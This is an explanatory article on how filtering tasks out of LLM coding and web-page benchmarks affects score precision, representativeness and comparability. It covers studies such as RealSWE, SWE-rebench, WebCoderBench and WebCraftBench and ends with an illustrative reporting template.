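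The finished set has 642 tasks, and at least one leading system has solved each of them. Dan and colleagues point out that this confirms every task is solvable. It also means the set has no task that every current system fails. The 11 systems score between 87.2% and 99.4%, and scores are already close at the top, with the first two 0.3 points apart. The set remains useful for comparing weaker or cheaper systems.

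The researchers also made a harder subset from the 51 tasks that at least two of five model families had failed. Selecting tasks this way can make those families look worse than they are, because a task that a model failed through bad luck is more likely to be included than one it passed through good luck. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash did about equally well on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solved 46 of the harder tasks and Gemini solved 30. If Gemini was one of the five families, the selection may have contributed to its low score. The effect may be small, because the researchers edited the instructions of 39 of the 51 tasks after choosing them.

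A benchmark builder can use models' results to decide which tasks to review rather than which to remove. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had two models attempt 5,600 requests without seeing the tests, and together the models solved 78%. For each remaining request, the researchers checked whether the tests required anything that the text left out, then either rewrote the request or kept it as "hard but fair". Keeping only solved tasks would have removed more than 1,200 requests. The agents they later tested completed an average of 95% of requests taken one at a time, so most of the unsolved requests were evidently solvable, at least after rewriting.

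### The cost in precision

A benchmark with fewer tasks gives a less precise score. If the tasks are a random sample from a larger set of possible tasks, the standard error of the score is:

standard error = √(s(1 − s) / n)

The standard error of a score is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score as a proportion and n is the number of tasks. At a score of 80%, cutting SWE-Bench Pro's public set by about 30%, from 731 tasks to 512, raises the standard error from 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points and the 95% margin of error from about 2.9 to 3.5 points.

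Losing tasks matters more in small benchmarks. Cuadron and Gupta list margins of error of 4.4 points for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 9.1 points for the 113 tasks of DeepSWE. These figures correspond to a score of 50%, where the margin is widest. Removing 30% of the tasks widens the margin by about a fifth, which would bring DeepSWE's to nearly 11 points.

However, a task that no model can pass adds to n without helping to distinguish the models. Suppose Models A and B have pass rates of 90% and 80% on sound tasks, as before, but neither can pass any flawed task. The table compares three benchmarks. The last column divides the difference between the scores by its standard error, so a higher number means a clearer result.

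| Benchmark | Difference between the scores | Standard error of the difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 sound and 219 impossible tasks | 7 points | 2.56 points | 2.7 |
| 512 sound tasks | 10 points | 2.21 points | 4.5 |
| 731 sound tasks | 10 points | 1.85 points | 5.4 |

Removing the 219 impossible tasks makes the comparison between the two models much clearer, even though the benchmark is smaller, while removing 219 sound tasks from the third benchmark makes the comparison less clear. These calculations treat the two models' results as independent. Comparing the results task by task would usually be more sensitive, but impossible tasks still would not help distinguish the models.

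Wrongly dropped tasks therefore account for most of the real loss of precision. A builder can recover some of it by repairing flawed tasks or adding new sound ones. Running the same models more often reduces variation between attempts but does not replace the missing tasks.

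## How well filtered tasks represent real requests

Even when a benchmark's tasks are sound and its measurements precise, its scores may not show how a model handles ordinary requests. *RealSWE* (August 2026) compares the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro with the prompts developers actually type, and tests whether the difference affects scores.

### What developers leave out of their prompts

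The real prompts come from sessions between developers and coding agents that *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gathered from public GitHub projects. The developers had installed a tool that records their sessions and had agreed to make the records public. The RealSWE researchers took the first request from each of 5,851 sessions and kept the requests to write new code or fix a bug. After removing text the user had not written, they had 718 prompts to compare with 1,229 problem statements from the two benchmarks.

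GPT-5.4 sorted the content of every prompt and problem statement into types of information based on GitHub's issue templates. A bug report can describe the failure, the steps to reproduce it, the desired behaviour and the environment. A feature request can describe the feature and the motivation for it. Both can also include miscellaneous details, such as links and dates.

Sparse requests, which contain a problem statement and at most some miscellaneous details, make up 88% of the real prompts but only 7% of the benchmark tasks. "Server crashes on empty input, fix it" is a typical sparse request. The table shows how often the other kinds of information appear.

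| Information | Real prompts | SWE-bench Verified and Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Desired behaviour (bug fixes) | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Steps to reproduce (bug fixes) | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Environment (bug fixes) | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Motivation (new features) | 8.9% | 96.1% |

The difference in length is smaller. Real prompts average 1,427 characters, while the averages for four benchmarks of this type range from 1,672 to 2,776. A user can make a prompt long by pasting in an error message without explaining what should happen instead.

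The 88% figure covers only prompts that people typed, which can differ from what an agent receives. The researchers removed 542 prompts written by language models, 523 of which were plans the coding agent Claude Code had drafted before starting work. If all 542 contained the details missing from the sparse prompts, only about half of the combined set would be sparse.

Developers also add information during the conversation. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 242 tasks from SWE-chat and 56 from a company's records, using whole conversations instead of just the opening messages. In 87.6% of these tasks, at least one requirement depends on something the user wrote after the opening message.

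Lu and colleagues measured how much the opening message misses by having a model write task descriptions from different parts of the record. For work done in a single session, descriptions based on the first message covered 49% of the requirements, and those based on the whole conversation covered 78%. For work spread over several sessions, the figures were 26% and 75%. The study included only work that changed at least 100 lines of code, so the opening message may cover more of the requirements for smaller jobs.

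### Sparse versions of 381 tasks

RealSWE then gave models sparse versions of benchmark tasks. It selected tasks that contained every type of information, so that it could remove one type at a time. For 101 bug fixes that lacked only environment details, it added them from the benchmark's container. After quality checks, the final set contained 192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests.

GPT-5.4 rewrote the requests in a casual style. Each rewrite kept the problem statement, and about a quarter also kept the miscellaneous details, to match the proportions in SWE-chat. The code and the gold patch stayed the same. Seven models attempted each version of every task three times.

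| Model | Original request | Sparse request | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | -8.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | -6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | -8.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | -5.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | -7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | -5.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | -4.0 |

The average success rate fell by 6.4 points overall, by 9.1 points on bug fixes and by 3.7 on feature requests. None of the seven models was among the strongest available, and the researchers caution that those may respond differently.

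MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second by overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The other 19 of the 21 pairs of models kept their order. The researchers report a statistically significant shift of 3.7 points between MiMo V2.5 Pro and Qwen3.7 Plus, but they counted a task as solved only if at least two of the three runs succeeded. The average rates in the table give a shift of 1.5 points. The test also doesn't correct for picking this pair out of 21, so the evidence for a real change in ranking is weak.

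The earlier *Saving SWE-Bench*, by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, also used patterns from real interactions to turn repository tasks into the kind of request a developer might type. According to *RealSWE*, this rewriting changed several properties of each request at once, making it hard to tell which ones affected performance. *RealSWE* therefore varied the style and each type of information separately, using four of the seven models.

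For bug fixes, removing the miscellaneous details, the environment and the reproduction steps together lowered the success rate by an average of only 1.8 points. Also removing the description of the desired behaviour lowered it by another 8.0 points, a statistically significant drop for all four models. One likely reason is that a failure can have several reasonable repairs, as in scikit-learn-14520. For feature requests, removing the motivation lowered the success rate by an average of 3.4 points, but the drop was clear for only one model. Changing the style alone had no significant effect, so benchmark builders have little reason to reject or rewrite a request just because it is casual.

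Some of the 6.4-point drop may come from unfair grading, because shortening a request can leave its task underspecified. SWE-Bench Pro tasks are especially vulnerable because RealSWE merged their lists of requirements into the request text before shortening it. Reviewers would need to check the shortened requests against the tests to separate unfair grading from a real loss of performance.

### How much of the gap comes from filtering

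The benchmark tasks may be more detailed than real prompts because people write GitHub issues differently from prompts, because reviewers removed unclear issues, or because builders rewrote the issues they kept. RealSWE did not analyse the original, unscreened SWE-bench, so its percentages alone cannot separate these causes. OpenAI's screening results can be used to set a limit on how much of the difference in detail the removals could explain.

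About 83 of the 1,229 benchmark tasks are sparse. Suppose all 83 are in SWE-bench Verified, where they would make up 16.6% of the 500 tasks. OpenAI's reviewers kept 31.7% of the tasks they examined. Even if every task they discarded had been sparse, the share before screening would have been:

68.3% + 31.7% × 16.6% = 73.6%

That is still 14 points below the 88% for real prompts, so at least some of the gap must come from choosing GitHub issues as the source rather than from filtering.

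The source probably accounts for more of the gap than this, because reviewers flagged only 38.3% of tasks for unclear issue text. If all of those tasks were sparse, along with 16.6% of the rest, the share before screening would be about 49%. The choice of source would then account for about 40 points of the gap and screening for about 32. A researcher could measure this share directly by sorting the text of all 1,699 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers labelled.

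Rewriting also makes SWE-Bench Pro tasks differ from real requests, because the benchmark's builders can add detail to a sparse issue instead of removing it. GPT-5.4 classified every SWE-Bench Pro task as formal in style, compared with 84.8% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which keeps the users' own text.

### Deliberately flawed prompts

Other researchers have deliberately added flaws to clear requests, which lets them compare different kinds of flaw. In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) took two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval (164 problems) and MBPP (974), and had GPT-4 write an incomplete, an ambiguous and a contradictory version of each problem. Five researchers reviewed these versions and judged that 85% were natural and 93% contained the intended flaw. The team corrected the others by hand.

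Seven models attempted the problems, and the original tests graded their code. The table shows the pass rates of GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-32B, the strongest of the seven on both sets of original problems.

| Model and problem set | Original | Incomplete | Ambiguous | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, HumanEval | 73.8% | 45.1% | 34.8% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, HumanEval | 86.0% | 61.1% | 56.1% | 8.5% |
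| GPT-4, MBPP | 38.6% | 10.4% | 15.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MBPP | 50.3% | 31.2% | 32.8% | 14.7% |

Newer models have long since overtaken all seven, so these rates are mainly of historical interest, but the experiment still shows what such a drop can mean. One MBPP problem asks for the volume of a triangular prism. The incomplete version leaves out the word "triangular", and a model given this version wrote a function that takes the area of the base as an input. This is a reasonable way to calculate the volume of a prism, but it failed the original tests, which still require the function to work out the area of a triangle first.

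Results on the contradictory versions are even harder to interpret, because a model can pass only by following whichever of the conflicting instructions the tests support. GPT-4's fall from 73.8% to 6.7% therefore shows that contradictions can make the tests almost impossible to pass, but it is weak evidence about the model's programming skill.

A follow-up study by Akli, Cordy and colleagues, *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026), shows that the effect of missing information depends on what else the request contains. They had GPT-5-mini remove one explicit constraint from each problem in HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, and tested ten models. The average pass rate fell by 11.8 points on HumanEval but by only 0.9 on LiveCodeBench, whose longer problem statements often give the same information in several places. For instance, a worked example may still suggest that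 a list contains only positive numbers after that constraint is removed from the text.

The average change on LiveCodeBench is small because changes in opposite directions partly offset each other. Removing a constraint turned about 39 passes per model into failures and about 29 failures into passes. In one problem about finding the shortest route through every city, a model used the wrong formula until the researchers removed the upper limit on the length of a road. They suggest that the limit had led the model to a familiar but unsuitable solution.

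RealSWE's 6.4-point drop falls between the two results, but the models and methods differ too much to compare the figures directly. A benchmark builder therefore can't use one study's figure to correct scores on another set of tasks.

### The case for clear tasks

A benchmark can be valid without imitating everyday use. If every model receives the same complete instructions, their scores are better evidence of differences in coding ability because they depend less on guessing what the user meant. Such a test can be useful even to someone who expects sparse requests. In the RealSWE experiment, for example, 19 of the 21 pairs of models ranked in the same order with complete and sparse requests. Failing an impossible request also provides little evidence about coding ability, so restoring such requests would make a coding benchmark more like real traffic without making it a better test.

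A long task description can also reflect what a user wanted more closely than the opening message does, even if the user never wrote it all in one message. The descriptions that Lu and colleagues wrote from whole conversations average 374 words, compared with 195 for the issues in the original SWE-bench. The researchers asked engineers at the company to check a sample of the tasks rebuilt from the engineers' own work. The engineers accepted the description in all 52 reviews that reached that stage, and rated 84.6% of the descriptions an exact match.

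These arguments justify a narrower claim than readers often take from a score. A model that solves 80% of clearly specified tasks may solve far fewer requests from people who give half the details and expect it to find out the rest. In SWE-chat, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, while Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of its turns. A test made of clear, single-message tasks does not measure how well a model recovers from a wrong guess, although benchmarks that reward clarifying questions cover part of this skill.

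Some kinds of work are absent from benchmarks mainly because the benchmarks grade patches, not because they filter for clarity. According to Baumann and colleagues, 12.1% of prompts in SWE-chat ask for new code and another 12.1% ask for debugging. Requests to explain existing code are more common, at 18.2%, and 12.6% of prompts concern git operations such as saving changes. A benchmark that grades patches leaves out most of this work, and so does RealSWE. SWE-chat is also an imperfect sample of developers, since it includes only people who chose to publish their sessions and about 69% of its data comes from Claude Code.

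### Reweighting scores to match real traffic

If a benchmark has enough tasks of each kind, users can adjust its score without collecting new tasks. They need the model's pass rate in each category and the share of real requests that belong to it. With three categories, the adjusted score is:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

Here p is the pass rate in a category and w is the category's share of real requests.

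The table below shows invented pass rates for two models. Its last two columns weight these rates by the shares of clear, intermediate and vague requests that Liu and colleagues reported for WebCoderBench (48.6%, 46.4% and 5.0%) and WebCraftBench (36.6%, 36.3% and 27.1%).

| | Clear | Intermediate | Vague | Score with WebCoderBench's mix | Score with WebCraftBench's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
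| Model A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Model B | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Model A scores higher on the first mix because it is better at clear requests, while Model B scores higher on the second because it does almost as well on vague requests as on clear ones. If clear and intermediate requests are equally common, B scores higher once vague requests exceed about 19% of the total. Someone choosing between the models therefore needs to know roughly how often their users make vague requests.

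The same method can adjust RealSWE's main result. About half of its 381 tasks are bug fixes, compared with 59.5% of the 718 real prompts. Weighting the two types of task by their shares of the real prompts increases the average drop from 6.4 to 6.9 points.

Reweighting can make a score less precise by giving a small category a large weight. Only 78 of WebCoderBench's 1,572 tasks are vague requests. Reweighting its results to match WebCraftBench's mix would give those 78 tasks 27.1% of the weight and raise the standard error of Model A's score from about 1.1 to 1.7 points. Model B's lead of 2.4 points would be no larger than the standard error of that lead, so the reversal could easily be due to chance.

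The tasks in each category must also resemble the real requests in that category, and filtering can prevent this. Giving sparse requests 88% of the weight in SWE-bench Verified and Pro combined would make the score depend mainly on about 83 tasks, with a margin of error of around 9.5 points for a model that solves half of them. The tasks from SWE-bench Verified are also ones that reviewers considered clear enough to keep, so models would probably do better on them than on sparse requests in general, and reweighting cannot correct this. RealSWE avoids the problem by rewriting detailed tasks instead of giving more weight to the few sparse ones.

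### Limits for requests outside the benchmark

If a builder removes an entire category, there is no pass rate to reweight. The results from the remaining tasks can only set limits on the model's success across all requests. If the builder removed a share r of the requests and the model succeeds on a share s of the rest, its overall success rate lies between:

lowest possible rate: (1 − r)s

highest possible rate: (1 − r)s + r

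Suppose the builder removed 20% of requests and the model scores 70% on the rest. If the model would fail every removed request, its success rate on all requests is 0.8 × 70%, or 56%. If it would succeed on all of them, the rate is 76%. Adding more tasks of the kinds already in the benchmark makes the 70% estimate more precise but does not narrow the 20-point range.

Baumann and colleagues make a similar calculation for sessions that SWE-chat may have missed. A language model rated the success of the recorded sessions at an average of 73.2 out of 100. If 20% of all sessions went unrecorded because users abandoned them, and those sessions would have scored zero, the true average would be 58.6. If 30% were missing, it would be 51.2.

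Only requests that belong to the target population should count towards r. For a web benchmark, that excludes requests to program a chip. It includes requests for web pages whose attachments were lost, if the score is supposed to describe everyone who wants a web page. Readers therefore cannot work out r from a single total like WebCoderBench's 3,428 removals.

Removing requests can also leave it uncertain which of two models is better overall. If Model C scores 70% and Model D scores 65% after the builder removes 20% of requests, D would still score higher on the full set if it beat C by more than 20 points on the removed ones. As with flawed tasks, such a reversal is harder when the share is smaller. With 5% removed, D would need to beat C by more than 95 points on those requests.

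A builder can narrow the range by testing a random sample of the removed requests, with people judging the results where automatic grading may be impossible. If a model satisfies 30 of 100 sampled requests, the estimate for all requests is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%, or 62%. The sampling error in that estimate is only about 1.8 points either way, because the removed requests make up a fifth of the total. The judges need to agree in advance on what counts as success when nobody could fulfil the request as written.

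## Comparing and reporting results from filtered benchmarks

Readers can reweight a score, or estimate what it leaves out, only if the benchmark's builder reports which tasks were removed. They also need to know whether two published scores came from the same test, because scores under one benchmark name can come from different tasks, graders or numbers of attempts. A gap between such scores may have little to do with the models.

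### Conditions for comparing two scores

Two scores are directly comparable if the models attempted the same tasks with the same materials, the same grader scored the results, and the testers handled failed runs the same way. To compare the models themselves, testers also have to use the same agent software, budget and number of attempts.

SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks, SWE-bench Lite has 300 and SWE-bench Verified has 500, and the tasks in each were chosen by different rules. GPT-4o's score on Verified was roughly double its score on the full set, so a model that scores 30% on the full set may well be better than one that scores 40% on Verified.

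Evaluators also run different subsets of Verified. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks, while OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. Epoch AI's 16 exclusions probably matter little, since they would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. They could change a score by at most 3.2 points, if a model solved all 484 tasks and none of the other 16, but earlier runs had solved at least 11 of those 16.

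The two lists share at least 461 tasks. If both testers publish results for each task, a reader can recalculate both scores on the shared ones. Otherwise the reader can only calculate a range for each score. For example, a model that solves 358 of 477 tasks scores 75.1%, but its score on all 500 could be from 71.6% to 76.2%.

Two evaluations can use the same tasks but give models different materials. Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the developers' fix, so the models it evaluates face a harder test than models that can look up the answer.

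In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its agent software, environments and token limits, and scores rose significantly on the same tasks. Epoch gave the new setup its own version number, retested key models, and now leaves the older results off its default chart. This is good practice because readers could otherwise mistake the higher scores for progress in the models.

The number of attempts can affect a score as much as the choice of tasks. *SWE-rebench* reports results from five runs of each model on Verified with one simple agent. DeepSeek-V3-0324 solved an average of 39.7% of the tasks per run, but solved 57.4% at least once in five runs. Llama 3.3 70B beat Llama 4 Maverick on the per-run average, 18.1% to 16.0%, but solved fewer tasks at least once, 31.6% to 39.2%. The paper warns that some teams report the at-least-once figure as if it were the per-run average.

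DeepSeek-V3-0324 solved 21.3% of newer tasks that the SWE-rebench team had collected automatically, 18 points below its score on SWE-bench Verified with the same agent. The team suspects that memorisation inflates some scores on Verified. It also acknowledges that some of its own tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue alone, a fault that people had screened for in Verified. Memorisation and filtering could therefore both contribute to the gap, and these results cannot separate their effects.

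### Partial runs and unscorable outputs

For WebCoderBench, Liu and colleagues tested 12 language models on all 1,572 requests. They tested two agents on only a random 165, because they had to enter the agents' requests by hand. Random selection should not favour either side, but the smaller sample makes the agents' averages about three times less precise. The published ranking nevertheless puts the agent Manus fifth, at 5.24%, just behind DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus at 6.26%. Recalculating the language models' scores on the same 165 requests would make the comparison fairer.

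The builders also left unscorable outputs out of the averages, and they describe four causes:

- The page has nothing to measure, such as no icons when the measure is icon style.
- An outside tool times out or cannot display the page.
- The page contains so many repeated characters that the judging model stops following its instructions.
- The page never finishes loading, or closes at once.

Leaving out the first kind is reasonable, because a page without icons has not failed at icon style. The last two are usually the model's fault, and a user would count them as failures. The second could be a reasonable omission or the model's fault. GPT-4o had no loading-speed score for 77 of its applications, compared with 13 for Qwen3-Coder-Plus. If both models averaged 80 on their scored applications and missing scores counted as zero, GPT-4o's average would fall to 76.1 and Qwen3-Coder-Plus's to 79.3.

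Liu and colleagues argue that zeros would distort the z-scores, which is a reason to report failures separately, as a percentage beside the score. They also argue that the number of missing scores doesn't differ greatly between models. This is hard to accept for loading speed, where one model has six times as many missing scores as another.

Exclusions can also leave very few pages on which to score a measure. MiniMax Agent scored 4.43% overall. Content quality contributed 6.27 points, so its other measures together were below average. Its best content result was for the quality of images and videos, which the benchmark could score on only 25 of its 165 pages.

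### Why z-scores change with the pool

WebCoderBench and WebCraftBench both combine their measures as z-scores, which show how many standard deviations a result is from the average of a pool. Changing the pool changes every score, even for models whose results stayed the same.

Suppose three models average 60, 70 and 80 points on one measure. The best model's z-score is +1.22. The builder then removes some tasks on which the other two did badly. Their averages rise to 70 and 78, while the best model's average stays at 80 and its z-score falls to +0.93.

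On a single measure, the order of the models would still follow their raw scores. An overall score that combines several measures has no such protection, because the standard deviation determines how much a one-point difference counts. WebCraftBench shows how large the effect can be. Its pool consists of 17 models, and MiniMax-M3 is far below the others at meeting the users' requirements. Leaving it out and recalculating from the published z-scores gives these overall scores:

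| Model | All 17 models | Without MiniMax-M3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.33 | 1.30 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 1.08 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

GPT-5.6-Sol loses its clear lead over Kimi-K3, although neither model's applications have changed. MiniMax-M3's low results had widened the spread of requirements scores, so differences between the other models counted for less. This had put Kimi-K3 at a disadvantage because it is the strongest model on requirements, while GPT-5.6-Sol is close to average on them and ranks where it does because of how its pages look.

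Liu and colleagues acknowledge that WebCraftBench's z-scores should not be compared across pools of models, and suggest using fixed reference averages and standard deviations in future. Old scores would then stay the same when a new model is added, but scores from different task lists would still not be comparable. A builder who changes the filter therefore has to recalculate every model's score on the new list. Publishing raw scores, as Liu and colleagues do for WebCraftBench, lets readers check the result.

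WebCraftBench calculates z-scores in two ways. Its comparison with human votes uses the spread among individual applications, while its leaderboard uses the spread among the models' averages. In the comparison with human votes, the automated score agreed with people on 73.8% of pairs with z-scores less than 0.25 apart and 93.8% of pairs at least 0.5 apart. Because the leaderboard uses a different spread, a 0.5 gap there can't be assumed to be as reliable.

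### Agreement with Code Arena

Ranks avoid some of these problems, and builders often compare their ranking with an established one. Liu and colleagues compared WebCraftBench with Code Arena and found a rank correlation of 0.890 across 17 shared models. The formula, when there are no ties, is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here, d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. With 17 models, a value of 0.890 means the squared differences add up to about 90, so a model's two ranks typically differ by a little over two places.

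The agreement is useful evidence because one leaderboard relies on human votes and the other on an automated tester and judge. Only the two GPT models used the same agent software, Codex, on both, and some models ran with different reasoning settings. Broad differences in ability evidently show up in both setups. Their requests are less independent, since WebCraftBench took its requests from a company's internal copy of Code Arena.

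The correlation of 0.890 is weak evidence about the order of models with similar ranks. Liu and colleagues point to four broadly consistent tiers: ranks 1–5, 6–10, 11–14 and 15–17. If two leaderboards agreed exactly on those tiers but ordered the models within each tier at random, their correlation would average 0.93. The lower observed value therefore doesn't show that the leaderboards agree on which of the top five models is best.

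The correlation also can't show how models handle the requests that WebCraftBench removed. If Code Arena drops similar requests, neither ranking reflects them. If it keeps them, they may be too small a share of the votes to change a model's rank. Rankings also don't measure how often models succeed, so the correlation would be the same even if every model failed almost all requests with lost attachments. A builder who wants to know how models handle the removed requests has to test models on a sample of them.

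### Private and public task sets

Only someone with access to the rejected requests can run that test. WebCoderBench and WebCraftBench keep their data private, citing legal constraints and business confidentiality, and add that this prevents leakage. Privacy does reduce leakage, which is a real advantage given how far memorisation has undermined SWE-bench Verified, but anyone who tests a commercial model through its provider's servers still sends the requests to that provider.

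The drawback is that outsiders have to trust the filter without being able to check it. They can't recalculate the scores under a different filtering rule or find a faulty grader, which they could do if the benchmark were public and its builder had also released the rejected tasks.

SWE-rebench combines public tasks with a steady supply of new ones. Its leaderboard compares each issue's date with each model's release date and marks results that may be contaminated. This approach works only while the team keeps collecting tasks.

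Builders who can't publish users' requests can let an outside reviewer inspect a random sample of kept and rejected requests under a confidentiality agreement. They can also publish a checksum of the task file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so readers can at least confirm that two scores came from the same list. WebCoderBench's builders plan to prepare a second batch of requests for release and check whether their findings hold on it. Releasing that batch's rejected requests too would let outsiders examine the filter.

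### Labels instead of deletion

A builder who can publish the tasks can label doubtful ones instead of deleting them. *SWE-rebench* labels each of its 21,336 tasks with the Lite rules it breaks and a model's ratings of its difficulty, issue text and tests. One task, which asks for an easier way to disable a date picker, breaks Lite's limits on the number of changed files and separate edits. The model rated its issue text 0 (clear) and its tests 2 (likely to reject reasonable solutions). A researcher could keep this task to study how models read requests but might drop it when comparing pass rates.

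Labels can be wrong, of course. The SWE-rebench team trained its labelling model on OpenAI's annotations and tested it on 413 held-out examples for each label:

| Label | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 81% | 76% |
| Fairness of the tests | 67% | 56% |
| Clarity of the issue | 79% | 80% |

The model's clarity labels were no more accurate than calling every issue clear, although the model did catch some unclear issues. Deleting tasks based on these labels would have been a mistake. Keeping the tasks and attaching the labels does less harm, because users can ignore the labels or replace them with better ones.

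The dataset's successor, *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026), removed issues that language models judged unclear, then used a model to label the remaining tasks for problems such as names that the tests require but the issue omits. One record labels its task clean with a confidence of 0.97 and marks six possible problems as absent. In a small comparison of tasks with similar languages and sizes of change, GLM-4.7 solved 34% of the clean tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 6% of the flagged ones. The labels evidently identify tasks that models fail, though some flagged tasks may be hard rather than flawed.

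OpenAI's annotations cover rejected tasks as well as accepted ones, which has made them useful to other researchers. The SWE-rebench team used them first to train its labelling model and later to test prompts for automated screening. Neither would have worked properly with only the accepted tasks, which include no examples of problems the reviewers considered severe.

Labelling tasks instead of deleting them lets each user choose a different subset, including one that favours their own model. The builder should therefore name one default subset for headline scores and give every other subset its own name. The builder should still delete tasks that contain private data or that nobody can run.

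### Counts and voting rules

Badertdinov and colleagues also publish the number of tasks left after each stage of filtering. The last stages were:

| After this stage | Tasks | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of projects | 583,809 | 21,692 |
| Working installation, with at least one test that the fix turns from fail to pass | 41,349 | 4,006 |
| Screening for unclear issues | 33,049 | 3,701 |
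| Same test results in three runs | 32,079 | 3,617 |

The installation stage removed 93% of tasks, and the clarity screen later removed 8,300, a fifth of those that reached it. The dataset is therefore probably biased mainly towards projects that an automated agent can install, which a single total would not show. Counts by stage still depend on the order of the stages, since a task that is both unclear and impossible to install is counted only under installation.

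A report should also state the voting rule exactly. Badertdinov and colleagues write that they kept a task only if all three judging models rated the issue adequate, so one negative rating was enough to remove it. But when they tested a "consensus" rule against OpenAI's annotations, it caught only 6% of the underspecified issues, while a single model caught 22%. A rule that needs only one negative rating should catch at least as many as each model alone, so the tested rule apparently required three negative ratings rather than one.

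### A reporting template

The template below is filled in for ShopPages, an invented benchmark of web pages for small businesses.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | How often a model satisfies a small-business owner's request for a web page in one attempt |
| Candidates | 1,000 requests, drawn at random from one month of traffic |
| Duplicates | 60 removed before review, leaving 940 |
| Removed by rule | Unclear 150, missing material 120, out of scope 90 |
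| Overlap | Unclear and missing material 30, unclear and out of scope 10, missing material and out of scope 15, all three 5 |
| Total removed by the rules | 310, leaving 630 tasks |
| Voting rule | Two of three reviewers must vote to remove; they then record every rule the request breaks |
| Reviewer agreement | Unanimous on 780 of 940 requests; kappa 0.74 |
| Version | 1.1, with looser checklists for 12 tasks; all models tested again |
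| Task list | Identifiers and checksum published; rejected requests published with labels, except those with private data |
| Materials | Original files for every task; no network access |
| Grader | Named judging model and version, with a published checklist for each task |
| Runs | One attempt per task, with the same agent software and budget |
| Failures | A page that does not load scores 0; if the judge crashes, the testers run it again |
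| Score on the 630 tasks | Model P 72%, Model Q 66% |
| Estimated score before filtering | Model P 58.5%, Model Q 56.9% |

The overlap counts let a reader check the total. The count for each pair in the table includes the five requests that broke all three rules, so the number removed is 150 + 120 + 90 − 30 − 10 − 15 + 5, or 310. Without these counts, a reader might add the first three numbers and get 360.

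Kappa measures how far the reviewers agreed beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Pairs of ShopPages reviewers gave the same verdict 88.7% of the time. They voted to keep about 68% of the time, so random voting at that rate would have produced 56.3% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.887 − 0.563) / (1 − 0.563), or 0.74. Correcting for chance matters most when nearly all requests are usable, because reviewers can then agree almost perfectly by approving everything without checking.

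The estimate before filtering covers only requests within the claim. The builder sets aside the 90 that were out of scope, which leaves 220 rejected requests that belong to the target population. Human judges examine the models' results on a random 100 of these and find that P satisfied 20 and Q satisfied 31. Weighting the two groups by size gives P's score:

(630 × 72% + 220 × 20%) / 850 = 58.5%

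The same calculation gives 56.9% for Q. P's lead shrinks from 6 points to 1.6, which is within sampling error. The builder can report that P is probably better on clear, complete requests, but not that it is better for small-business owners in general.
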